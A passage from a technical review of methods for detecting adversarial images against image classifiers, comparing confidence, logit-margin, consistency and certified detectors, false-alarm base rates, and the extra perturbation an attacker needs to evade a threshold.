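| Embedding drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The rule in the first row uses low confidence as a sign of attack. At 8/255, the classifier was less confident about a random attacked picture than about a random clean one only 2.3% of the time. Confidence still distinguished attacked pictures from clean ones well, but high confidence was the sign of attack.

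These values also limit the share of attacked pictures that any confidence threshold could catch. Suppose a defender flags the least confident pictures and accepts a false positive rate of 5%. Every flagged attacked picture is then less confident than at least 95% of clean ones, so if a share u of attacked pictures is flagged, the AUROC must be at least 0.95u. At the largest budget the AUROC is 0.023, so u can be at most 0.023/0.95, or 2.4%. The limit is 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 2/255.

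The test comes close to the controlled sweep that earlier experiments lacked, because the networks and the attack stayed the same while the budget grew. Part of the change between 2/255 and 4/255 could come from attacks that failed at 2/255. Failed attacks are a less likely explanation for the drop between 4/255 and 8/255, because in a separate test on four of the networks, PGD with 20 steps already succeeded on 98% of pictures at 4/255. Most of the later drop probably came from the networks becoming more confident in their wrong predictions.

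A defender could reverse the rule and flag the most confident images, which would give an AUROC of 0.977 at 8/255. But it would be least likely to flag the images that minimal-norm attacks leave at the decision boundary.

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, found the same division between attacks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They tested a VGG16 network and a vision transformer, counting only successful attacks on pictures the model had labelled correctly. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.96 on Carlini-Wagner images and 0.93 to 0.96 on DeepFool images, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on images from the basic iterative method and PGD. They attribute the higher scores to attack settings that left the wrong label only slightly ahead.

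Prediction confidence was about as high on their fixed-budget images as on clean pictures, whereas in the CIFAR-10 experiment it was higher on the fixed-budget images. A threshold that flags low confidence fails in either case. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of correctly labelled clean pictures missed 30% of Carlini-Wagner images on both networks and between 69% and 85% of the fixed-budget ones.

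### Altering the picture again

A confident wrong answer may still change if the picture is altered a little more, and a defender can test for this. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an early form of the test. The defender runs the picture through the classifier, simplifies it, for instance by reducing the number of brightness levels or smoothing it, and runs it through again. The suspicion score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. If the classifier is certain of "cat" before and certain of "dog" after, the score is 1 + 1 = 2, the highest possible value. If confidence in "cat" falls from 99% to 97% and "dog" gains the difference, the score is 0.04.

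Kalita and Singh used six mild alterations:

- rotation by 2 degrees
- a 10% increase in brightness
- a 10% increase in contrast
- faint random noise
- a slight blur
- JPEG compression

Label stability is the share of these alterations that leave the label unchanged. The consistency score is the average of label stability and 1 minus the mean change in confidence. A lower score makes an image more suspicious. If five of the six alterations keep the label and confidence changes by 0.10 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.90)/2 = 0.867. Kalita and Singh had predicted that this score would detect PGD images better than confidence or the logit margin, and it did so in all 42 runs at every budget.

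Altering the images with noise alone almost completely failed at the larger budgets, as expected for images well past the boundary. Kalita and Singh argue that smoothing works differently because it partly removes the attacker's perturbation, which can make the confident prediction collapse.

The inequality that linked margins to perturbation sizes also implies that an alteration can change a picture's label only if it moves the logits by at least the logit margin divided by √2. For a margin of 10, that distance is 7.07. As the PGD budget grows, the wrong class's margin tends to grow too, so fewer alterations can move the logits far enough. This probably explains why the consistency score's AUROC fell from 0.829 to 0.726.

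Scores based on the network's internal activations do not depend on the label changing. Embedding drift measures how far the same six alterations move the activations in the last layer before the logits, and it detected PGD images best at every budget. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far those activations are from the typical pattern for clean images, allowing for normal variation. Its detection improved as the budget grew, perhaps because stronger attacks pushed the activations further from that pattern.

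On clean pictures, confidence separated the 14 networks' correct labels from their mistakes slightly better than the consistency score did, with an AUROC of 0.920 against 0.904, so consistency is not a better general measure of trust. The consistency check also needs seven classifications per picture, and in timing tests it took about 8 to 15 times as long as a single classification. Kalita and Singh also compared clean pictures with similar margins on other networks. How far the logits moved barely predicted whether the label was right, with an AUROC of 0.515, so without an attacker the margin already contains most of the information the alterations could provide.

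They also turned the inequality into a guarantee for ordinary pictures. For each of 1,000 calibration pictures, they recorded √2 times the largest logit change that any of the six alterations caused. For a 5% risk, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these values, and a new picture passes if its margin exceeds that threshold. About 23% of pictures passed. On average, 0.02% of pictures passed and changed their label, and this share never exceeded 0.3% in 84 runs. The guarantee assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures. An attacker breaks this assumption, and PGD can produce the large margin needed to pass.

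Kalita and Singh also ran PGD with a penalty for changes under the six alterations. The strongest penalty cut the consistency score's AUROC to 0.09 at 4/255 and 0.05 at 8/255. It also reduced the share of attacks that changed the label from at least 98% to 6% and 9%, respectively.

Capelli and colleagues found that feature squeezing worked on all four of their attacks, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.97, but it added about 290 times the normal classification time on VGG16 and 180 times on the transformer, mainly because of one slow smoothing filter. Their own method compares activations in many layers with the usual pattern for the predicted class. It had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.95 and added less than three times the normal classification time.

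### An upper limit on the logits

The cheapest response to overconfident attacks is the high-logit rule described earlier, which sets a limit for each class. To estimate how much it would catch, Ozbulak and colleagues used limits just high enough to flag no genuine pictures and generated up to 5,000 attacked images per data set with the basic iterative and Carlini-Wagner attacks. For each class, they took the highest logit that any attack had reached and calculated

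share covered = (highest attacked logit − limit) / highest attacked logit

The average share was 26% for a small network on MNIST, 68% for one on CIFAR-10, and between 75% and 89% for three ImageNet networks. The share rises with image resolution because an attacker with more pixels to change can raise the logits much higher. On ImageNet, the highest attacked logits were about 200 times those on MNIST.

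Ozbulak and colleagues present these figures as the approximate proportion of attacked images detected, but the formula measures the share of the logit range that the detector covers, not the share of images. If the limit is 50 and the strongest attack reaches 250, the formula gives 80%, even if nearly all attackers stop at a logit of 40 and the detector misses them.

Results from Aigrain and Detyniecki show that this can happen even with fixed-budget attacks. On their MNIST network, the highest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly labelled digits, 10.8 for basic iterative images and 8.8 for fast gradient sign images. An upper limit that accepts nearly all clean digits would accept most of these attacked images too. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can easily keep the logits below the limit.

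### Detectors that learn from all the logits

Aigrain and Detyniecki replaced the fixed rules with a small neural network with three layers of 128 units. It takes every logit as input and estimates whether the classifier's label is correct. They trained it on 5,000 ordinary pictures and 700 examples of each kind of failure, including three attacks, random noise and pictures from unrelated data sets. The table compares its AUROC with that of softmax confidence.

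| Attack | MNIST, confidence | MNIST, all logits | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-10, all logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 0.760 | 0.958 | 0.144 | 0.979 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.856 | 0.979 | 0.895 | 0.944 |
| DeepFool | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.890 |

On CIFAR-10, with thresholds that accepted 95% of clean pictures, confidence missed 99.9% of the images attacked with the basic iterative method, while the small network missed 7.3%. But on DeepFool images, the small network missed 71.6% and confidence missed 50.8%. The support vector machine of Uelwer and colleagues had a similar but much smaller disadvantage on the boundary attack. A detector that must recognise many kinds of failure can lose some accuracy on the kind that a simple threshold handles best.

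Both learned detectors were also tested on the same kinds of attack they were trained on, so their results are weak evidence of how well they would detect an unfamiliar attack. Aigrain and Detyniecki name the need for attacked examples as one of their method's main drawbacks.

Detectors with access to a network's internal layers have since reached much lower false positive rates. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) averages the scores of three small detectors that read the internal features of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. A support vector machine must then confirm each alarm. On ImageNet, with a budget of 3/255, this method caught 99.97% of successful 40-step PGD attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal pictures. The best competing method caught 95.56% with 89 false alarms. The detectors were trained on PGD images at the same budget, and the attacks targeted only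 the classifier.

### Confidence under a sliding mask

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, hide part of the picture instead of altering all of it. They slide a small dark square across the picture and classify it at each position. They then calculate the entropy of each list of probabilities, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and average the results:

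H = (1/n) Σᵢ ( −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ )

Here n is the number of mask positions and pᵢⱼ is the probability of class j with the mask at position i. A certain prediction has an entropy of 0, and an even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. The detector flags a picture if the average entropy exceeds a threshold, 0.1 by default. With two classes, an entropy of 0.1 corresponds to a confidence of about 98.7%, so even mild uncertainty can trigger the detector.

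The average, which Li and colleagues describe as a measure of how much confidence fluctuates under the mask, also rises when confidence is low but steady. For example, a picture that stays at 50% for each of two classes under every mask scores 1 bit. The score therefore overlaps with the gap rule and probably shares its weakness against confident errors.

The results largely fit that expectation. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 with 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a 7 by 7 pixel mask. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and detection rates. JSMA is an attack that changes a few influential pixels.

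| Attack | Accuracy | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 96.0% | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 90.0% | 95% | 15% |
| Fast gradient sign | 85.5% | 93% | 22% |
| PGD | 76.0% | 75% | 23% |
| Basic iterative | 62.5% | 81% | 56% |

The false positive rate varies because Li and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each attack. A defender who does not know the attack cannot do this. To catch 81% of the basic iterative images, the detector had to flag more than half of the clean images. Changing the mask size did not solve the problem, since accuracy on this attack was 60.5% with both 3 by 3 and 9 by 9 pixel masks.

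Li and colleagues compared their detector with adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images. The results for PGD aren't directly comparable. The detector's 76% accuracy is the share of clean and attacked images it identified correctly, where guessing would give 50%, while the trained classifiers' figure of about 47% is the share of attacked images they still labeled correctly. Li and colleagues did not compare their detector with the entropy of the unmasked image, which would have shown more clearly what the mask adds.

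The detector's accuracy also depends on how confident the classifier is on clean pictures. With a less accurate ResNet-18, which labelled 80.8% of pictures correctly, the entropy of clean pictures was higher and overlapped more with that of attacked pictures. The detector's accuracy fell from 90% to 73.5% on DeepFool images and from 62.5% to 52% on basic iterative images.

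## False alarms, and guaranteed detection within a known perturbation size

A detector that flags uncertain predictions also flags unattacked images, because a network gives similar scores to its top two classes on many ordinary images. Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on how often these false alarms occur compared with attacks.

### Clean pictures with small gaps

Networks tend to have small margins on unattacked pictures that they mislabel. Kalita and Singh tested four networks on each of four data sets. A correctly labelled picture had a larger logit margin than a mislabelled one about 95% of the time on STL-10, a set of natural photographs, 88% on CIFAR-10 and 77% on a set of retinal scans. The networks correctly labelled 98.9% of the pictures that passed the calibrated margin threshold described earlier, and 82.6% of the rest.

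Classifiers make many ordinary errors with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an average confidence of 86% on misclassified MNIST digits and 66% on misclassified CIFAR-100 images.

Pictures unlike the training data also tend to get lower scores. When Hendrycks and Gimpel showed their CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of scenes from another data set, its average confidence was 72%, and a correctly classified CIFAR-10 picture had higher confidence than a scene 95% of the time. Their digit classifier's average confidence on printed letters was much higher, at 92%, although none of its classes was a letter. Pictures from the same data set can also be unfamiliar. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) separates uncertainty caused by poor learning from uncertainty caused by an ambiguous picture. The CIFAR-10 pictures with the highest share of uncertainty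 from poor learning included objects at unusual angles and closely cropped objects.

The evidence that ambiguous pictures have a small gap is weaker, although they are the most obvious candidates. CIFAR-10H is a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which about 50 people labelled each picture. According to *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), its ambiguous pictures are typically low-resolution, with details that fit several classes. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared people's labels with the scores of eight networks, on CIFAR-10H and on a set of facial expressions. The rank correlation between a network's uncertainty and human disagreement was only 0.24 to 0.55.

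They also found that for 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H pictures, people disagreed on the label while all eight networks chose the same one. That figure probably overstates the mismatch, because a single dissenting vote among 51 counts as disagreement, and eight networks can agree on a label even if each has only a small gap between its top two classes. The correlations are better evidence, and they suggest that networks are often confident about pictures that people disagree on.

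Networks can remain confident on noisy images that they often misclassify. In Kalita and Singh's tests on CIFAR-10 images with several types of added noise, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points. A small gap between the top two classes is therefore a sign of uncertainty, which can have causes other than an attack. The gap can also be large on images where the network should be uncertain.

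### How many alarms are real

Suppose one picture in 1,000 is attacked, and a detector flags 95% of attacked pictures and 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 pictures, 100 are attacked, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean pictures. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about one in 54.

The alarm is still informative. It raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 1.9%, close to the nineteenfold increase that the ratio of 95% to 5% suggests. But an event that was very unlikely remains unlikely after a nineteenfold increase. With the detection rate fixed at 95%, the share of alarms that are real depends on the other two quantities as follows:

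| Attacked pictures | False positive rate 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.7% |

Improving the detection rate barely helps. If the detector in the example caught all 100 attacks, one alarm in 51 would be real.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000.

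A detector with a good AUROC can still raise more false alarms than true ones when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector of hijacked AI agents with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of difficult harmless ones. The gap rule probably also flags difficult harmless images more often, so a false positive rate measured on clear photographs may be too low for a camera that often produces blurred or badly framed ones.

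Wan and Yang's CLIP detector raises 27 false alarms per 100,000 normal pictures, which is much closer to a usable rate. If one picture in 1,000 were attacked and the detector kept its published detection rate, about 79% of its alarms would be real. At one attack in 100,000, it would raise about 27 false alarms for each attack it caught.

Establishing such a low rate takes many clean pictures. Wan and Yang used 50,000 to set the threshold and another 100,000 to test it. Kwon and colleagues tested the gap rule on only 1,000 clean pictures per data set. If the rule's actual false positive rate were 0.3%, a test of that size would still have about a 5% chance of showing no false alarms.

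### A threshold with a guarantee

Kwon and colleagues chose their threshold by looking at the gaps that one attack produced, so it promises nothing about other attacks. Zhang and colleagues instead calculate a threshold from the inequality proved earlier:

wrong-class margin ≤ √2 · L · size − clean margin

The defender first declares a maximum L2 size, ε, that the detector should cover. The clean margin is unknown, because the defender sees only the altered picture, but it cannot be negative. Dropping it gives a limit that holds for every successful attack of size ε or less:

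wrong-class margin ≤ √2 · L · ε

A detector that flags every picture whose logit margin is at or below this limit catches all of these attacks. This is the gap rule with threshold T = √2·L·ε. For a network with L = 1 and a declared size of ε = 0.3, T is 0.42.

The guarantee holds however the attacker found the perturbation, so it covers fixed-budget attacks, even though they defeated the gap rule in the tests described earlier. Those attacks reached large margins because the logits of ordinary networks can change steeply over a short distance. A network whose logits change this steeply has a large L, which raises the threshold and can put most clean pictures below it too.

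The guarantee also places no limit on false alarms. A detector that flagged every picture would satisfy it. To see how many clean pictures the rule flags in practice, Zhang and colleagues applied it to SortNet, a type of network designed to have L = 1, on CIFAR-10:

| Declared L2 size | Successful attacks flagged (guaranteed) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 31.5% |
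| 0.5 | 100% | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 95.0% |

They compare this with a rule that flags a picture if SortNet's certified radius, the size below which no perturbation can change the label, is less than ε. That rule flagged 59.0% of clean pictures when ε was 0.3, nearly twice as many. But if the radius is the margin divided by √2·L, as in the bound given earlier, the two rules are identical. The improvement must therefore come from how they calculated the radius for the comparison, not from the inequality itself.

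### Two detectors for ordinary networks

Nobody knows L for an ordinary network, and the proven upper bounds are often so loose that the threshold would exceed every clean margin. Zhang and colleagues replace L with a separate estimate for each picture, and replace the unseen clean picture with one the defender can produce.

Their first detector attacks the incoming picture itself:

1. Record the predicted class and its margin, q.
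2. Run an attack on the picture for up to ten steps, staying within distance ε of it and stopping if the label changes.
3. Measure the margin of the originally predicted class on the result, q′. This is negative if another class now leads.
4. Estimate L as (q − q′) / (√2·ε).
5. Flag the picture if q + q′ ≤ √2 · (estimate of L) · ε.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and a picture has a margin of 2. If the defender's perturbation changes the margin to −3, the estimate of L is 35.4. The sum of the margins is −1, below the limit of 5, so the detector flags the picture. If the margin falls only to 0.5, the estimate is 10.6 and the sum is 2.5, above the limit of 1.5, so the picture passes.

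Substituting step 4 into step 5 turns the right-hand side into q − q′, so the test reduces to q′ ≤ 0. The detector therefore flags a picture exactly when the defender's own attack, within the declared size, changes the picture's label or produces a tie.

The detector works on confident errors because a picture with a different label is still nearby. If an attacker changed a picture's label by moving it at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered version. A perfect search would always find the original or another picture with a different label, so it would detect every attack within the declared size without needing L. The detector's search takes only ten steps along the gradient, so it can miss attacks.

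The detector raises a false alarm on a clean picture whenever the defender can change its label with a perturbation of size ε, so the false positive rate should be roughly the success rate of an attack on clean pictures. On a CIFAR-10 VGG16 network, the basic iterative method changed 20.3% of labels at a size of 0.1 and 78.5% at 0.5. The detector's false positive rates were somewhat higher, at 29.5% and 92.7%, probably in part because they include clean pictures that the network already mislabels, many of which are close to a decision boundary.

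The second detector adds what Zhang and colleagues call a local centroid, a nearby point where the margin of the predicted class is as large as possible. The defender looks for it with ten steps that each raise the margin. An attacked picture near the decision boundary usually has to travel a long way to reach such a point, and for a successful attack within the declared size,

distance to centroid ≥ (centroid margin + clean margin) / (√2·L) − ε

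The proof applies the earlier inequality to the clean picture and the centroid, which have different labels. The distance between them is at most ε plus the distance from the attacked picture to the centroid. In practice, the detector uses q′ in place of the clean margin and estimates L from the centroid and the defender's perturbed picture.

If both detectors use the same perturbed picture, the second flags everything the first flags and sometimes a little more. Their false positive rates differed by at most 2.5 percentage points on VGG16 and ResNet-50.

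### What is proved and what was only observed

Neither detector has an unconditional guarantee on an ordinary network, because its estimate of L may be too low. Zhang and colleagues prove that a detector must flag a particular attacked picture if its estimate of L is large enough for the inequality to hold between the relevant pair of points. For the second detector, the guarantee also requires that the defender's perturbation changed the label. Zhang and colleagues call an attack certified if it meets these conditions.

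When the attacker has used the whole budget, the requirement for the first detector is that the defender's perturbation gives another class a lead at least as large as the clean original's margin for its own class. In the numerical example, the other class leads by 3, so the attack counts as certified if the clean margin was 2.5 but not if it was 4, although the detector flags the picture in both cases.

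Checking the condition requires the clean original image. Researchers have it in an experiment, but a defender in deployment does not, and so cannot tell which alarms are certified. The certified share therefore measures how often the theory explains a detection, and does not guarantee that the next attack will be detected.

The table gives results for the second detector on ordinary, pretrained networks. The attacks are successful basic iterative ones within the declared size.

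| Network and data | L2 size | Attacks flagged | Flagged with a certificate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 100% | 62.4% | 15.6% |
| | 0.1 | 100% | 75.0% | 29.9% |
| | 0.3 | 100% | 80.4% | 75.8% |
| | 0.5 | 100% | 78.8% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.7% | 63.8% | 9.4% |
| | 0.5 | 99.3% | 80.4% | 32.8% |
| | 1.0 | 99.8% | 76.3% | 53.5% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | 100% | 63.0% | 3.6% |
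| | 0.5 | 99.0% | 72.3% | 15.4% |
| | 1.0 | 99.3% | 77.5% | 26.6% |

On VGG16, the detector flagged all of these attacks and at least 99.8% of successful images from three other attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that 62% to 82% of detections had a certificate across their two detectors. The remaining detections are evidence only about the attacks they ran, as with any other detector.

Making several estimates of L and keeping the largest can raise the certified share. On VGG16 at a perturbation size of 0.1, this increased the second detector's share from 75.0% to 89.5% and raised the false positive rate by 2 percentage points. Detection rates hardly changed, since they were already near 100%.

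ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, has the lowest false positive rate in the table, at 3.6%. Even at that rate, only about one alarm in 37 would be real if one picture in 1,000 were attacked. An earlier detector, A²D, which measures how large a perturbation is needed to change a picture's label, flagged 89.5% of the same kind of attack with a false positive rate of 11.2%. At perturbation sizes of 0.5 and 1.0, A²D had the lower false positive rate but missed more attacks.

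The declared sizes are also small. On CIFAR-10, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations had a median size of 0.15 on a different network. A detector declared for 0.1 would leave more than half of those attacks outside its guarantee, and it already flags 29.9% of clean pictures on VGG16. The common L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 size of up to 1.74 on these pictures.

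When Zhang and colleagues adapted the second detector to the L-infinity norm, it flagged 90.5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures at a perturbation size of 2/255. They attribute this to a larger Lipschitz constant under that norm. One would also expect roughly this rate from the L2 figures. Shifting every value by 2/255 gives an L2 size of 0.43, and at that size the L2 version flags around 90% of clean pictures.

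The false positive rate can fall sharply if clean pictures are harder to attack. Zhang and colleagues retrained VGG16 on attacked images with perturbations of up to 0.5. At that size, the second detector's false positive rate fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the detector still flagged 99.6% of successful attacks. At a size of 0.1, the rate fell from 29.9% to 7.6%. The rate fell with the same detector because the retrained network had fewer clean pictures whose labels the defender could change within the declared size.

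Both detectors need much more computation than the gap rule. The second averaged 0.15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 0.42 seconds per ImageNet image on a V100 GPU.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Other detectors also depend on a robust classifier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any detector robust at size ε can be turned into a classifier robust at size ε/2. The paper calls a detector robust on a picture at size ε if it accepts the clean version with the correct label, and either correctly labels or rejects every version within ε of it.

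Suppose an attacker moves a clean picture by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered picture, the classifier uses its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the altered picture for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. Such a picture exists because the clean original is within that distance. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector would have rejected it if its label were wrong. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

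The search is far too slow to be practical on a neural network. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because nobody has found a way to build more robust classifiers using this kind of extra computation, and the construction needs no more training data than the detector did. If such a method existed, a strong detector would be less surprising.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any picture that has a differently labelled picture within ε/2. If an attacker moves a robust picture by ε and changes its label, the midpoint of the move is within ε/2 of the original and therefore still has the correct label. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of the altered picture, so the detector finds the disagreement. The first detector of Zhang and colleagues is almost the same, but it searches the full distance ε. This wider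 search avoids misses without relying on a robust classifier, but it raises more false alarms.

Published guarantees closely match the factor of two. Tramèr cites a classifier proven robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at an L-infinity perturbation size of 4/255, and a detector proven robust on 37% at 8/255.

The result gives a quick way to check whether claims about a detector are plausible. Tramèr adds the false positive rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate to get an upper limit on the detector's robust error, then compares the implied classifier with the best known one. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of at least 75% at an L2 size of 2.9. This would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks of size 1.45, but the best classifier at the time had only 30% accuracy at that size.

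Zhang and colleagues' results pass this check because their detector raises many false alarms. At a size of 0.5, the detector on the retrained VGG16 rejects 32.2% of clean pictures, so it can be robust on at most 67.8% of them. The implied classifier would therefore need at most 67.8% accuracy at a size of 0.25. Tramèr's survey already includes a CIFAR-10 classifier with 66% accuracy at 0.85, so the claim is unsurprising.

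Of the 14 detectors in the survey, 12 fail the check, because their published figures imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. None of the papers claimed such an advance. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the detectors were tested only against a fixed set of attacks, designed without the detector in mind, and the results were treated as if they covered every attack of the same size. Stronger attacks later broke several of these detectors.

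## What evading the rule costs an attacker who knows it

Kwon and colleagues tested the gap rule on attackers who did not try to evade it. An attacker who knows the threshold T can push a picture further past the decision boundary, until the wrong class leads by more than T and the detector accepts it. This takes a larger perturbation, which might make the attack fail or become noticeable. The rule's value against such an attacker depends on how much larger the perturbation has to be.

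### The price in a linear classifier

The earlier calculation for the constant κ also gives the extra perturbation needed to evade the rule. In a linear classifier, giving the wrong class a lead equal to the threshold T requires a perturbation 1 + T/m times as large as the smallest one that reaches the boundary, where m is the clean margin. With a threshold of 2 and a clean margin of 10, the perturbation must be 20% larger.

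| Threshold on the logit gap | Clean margin | Extra perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.64 (average for MNIST) | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.62 (average for CIFAR-10) | 15% |
| 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 5.3 | 10 | 53% |

The two averages come from the study by Kwon and colleagues. When two classes hold all the probability, the last threshold corresponds to a probability gap of 0.99, so even requiring near-certainty would increase the perturbation size by only about half.

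A defender can force the attacker to use a larger perturbation by raising T, but the rule also flags any clean picture whose margin m is below T. In the linear case, evading the rule takes twice the smallest perturbation that changes the label when T equals m, so the attacker never needs more than that for a picture the detector accepts in its original form. Forcing the attacker to exceed the smallest perturbation by at least 50% for half of all pictures would require a T of at least half the median clean margin, and every clean picture with a margin below T would raise a false alarm.

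In a real network, the extra perturbation needed to evade the rule can be more or less than T/m. It is less if the margin changes faster beyond the boundary than before it, and more if a third class's score gains on the wrong class's, because the lead then grows more slowly.

### When the difference is visible

In the earlier example, a CIFAR-10 picture is 0.27 from its boundary, and its margin changes by 37 per unit of L2 distance. Evading a threshold of 2 adds 0.054 to the perturbation size, a 20% increase that still leaves it very small. Spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values, the increase is about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness step per value.

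Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to say whether photographs of birds had been altered. People did poorly at the smallest L-infinity perturbation sizes. Most noticed the change at 4/255, and more than 80% did at 8/255. The accuracy of two ordinary bird classifiers fell from 74% and 77% on clean photographs to less than 0.2% at only 1/255.

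For nearly all of these photographs, the attacker's perturbation would have to be at least four times as large before most people noticed it. In the linear case, the gap rule would require an increase that large only if its threshold were three times the clean margin, and a threshold that high would flag most clean pictures. A 20% increase could make the perturbation noticeable in a picture that already needs one of about 3.5/255, but few pictures need one that large unless the classifier is unusually resistant to attack.

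The participants also knew what to look for, because Redgrave and Czajka had shown them examples. Someone who did not suspect an attack would probably notice less. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) points out that the argument from visibility assumes a person inspects pictures before they reach the classifier. Many automatic systems have no human inspector. Even when there is one, a pixel norm is an imperfect measure of visibility, since people can miss some large changes and notice some small ones.

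### Requiring a normal-looking softmax output

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured what an attacker has to give up to make the softmax output look normal in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016). They used CIFAR-10 images that their network classified correctly, and scored each softmax output by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution. With ten classes, this score is 2.30 for a prediction with all its probability on one class, 1.61 for an even split between two classes and 0 for an even split among all ten. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the label within 1,000 steps and ended with a score close to the average for clean images.

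| Permitted distance from the clean average | L2 size | Same L2 size as shifting every value by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.43 | 2/255 | 100% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.38 | 6/255 | 83% |
| ½ standard deviation | 1.08 | 5/255 | 63% |
| ¼ standard deviation | 2.82 | 13/255 | 70% |

The perturbations became 2.5 to 6.6 times as large, and between 17% and 37% of the attacks failed. According to the linear calculation, matching a picture's own clean margin should only double the perturbation.

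Part of the difference probably comes from the search. Any picture that meets the half-deviation limit also meets the one-deviation limit, so tightening the limit cannot reduce the smallest perturbation a given picture needs. But the measured size fell from 1.38 to 1.08. The search must have missed smaller perturbations in the looser test, or the successes in the stricter test came from easier pictures. The test was also harsher than the gap rule, because it rejected outputs with too much confidence as well as those with too little.

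A later experiment with a more efficient attack found that evasion required much less added distortion. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, compared detectors on Carlini-Wagner images with κ set to 0 and to 8. On ImageNet, the higher setting hardly changed the perturbation size but made detection by softmax confidence significantly worse. On CIFAR-10, raising κ lowered the AUROC of confidence to about 0.5 or below, and the paper describes the added distortion as imperceptible. Bahat and colleagues were defending a rival detector, so they had a reason to make confidence look weak. Even so, their test is closer to the gap rule than Hendrycks and Gimpel's, because it only required the wrong class to lead by a set margin.

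### The trade-off in SafetyNet

A confident error might be easier to detect by other means. In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) built a detector that reduces the activations in a network's late layers to a coarse code and compares it with codes from known examples. They found that adversarial images that the network misclassified with high confidence tended to produce more abnormal activations and were easier to detect. Images that had barely crossed the decision boundary, such as those from DeepFool, were sometimes hard to detect.

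They therefore added a second test, which rejects a picture if the second-highest class probability divided by the highest exceeds a limit. This ratio equals e^(−m), where m is the gap between the top two logits, so the test is equivalent to the gap rule on logits. With their CIFAR-10 limit of 0.25, which corresponds to a logit gap of 1.39, the test rejected 7.2% of clean pictures.

The next table shows the share of attacks on CIFAR-10 that changed the label and escaped detection. The attacks were designed to fool both the classifier and a detector that takes its activations as input. Lu and colleagues compared their detector with an earlier one, a small neural network attached to the classifier.

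| Attack | SafetyNet codes alone | Codes and ratio test | Detector network alone | Network and ratio test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (few pixels changed) | 19.7% | 9.9% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| L2 | 18.7% | 7.3% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Fast gradient sign | 6.9% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| DeepFool | 22.0% | 8.3% | 96.2% | 35.4% |

Adding the ratio test to the SafetyNet codes at least halved the share of attacks that escaped detection. Attacks on that detector had an average confidence of 69% to 75%, compared with 95% for clean pictures, so many failed the ratio test. The L0 and L2 attacks on the detector network, by contrast, kept an average confidence of about 96%, and the ratio test rejected a smaller share of their images than of clean pictures.

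The gap rule can therefore strengthen another detector if evading that detector lowers confidence. But Lu and colleagues describe attacks on the classifier and the activation detector, not on the ratio test, so their results do not show how much harder an attack becomes when it must account for all three.

### Whether other checks would notice

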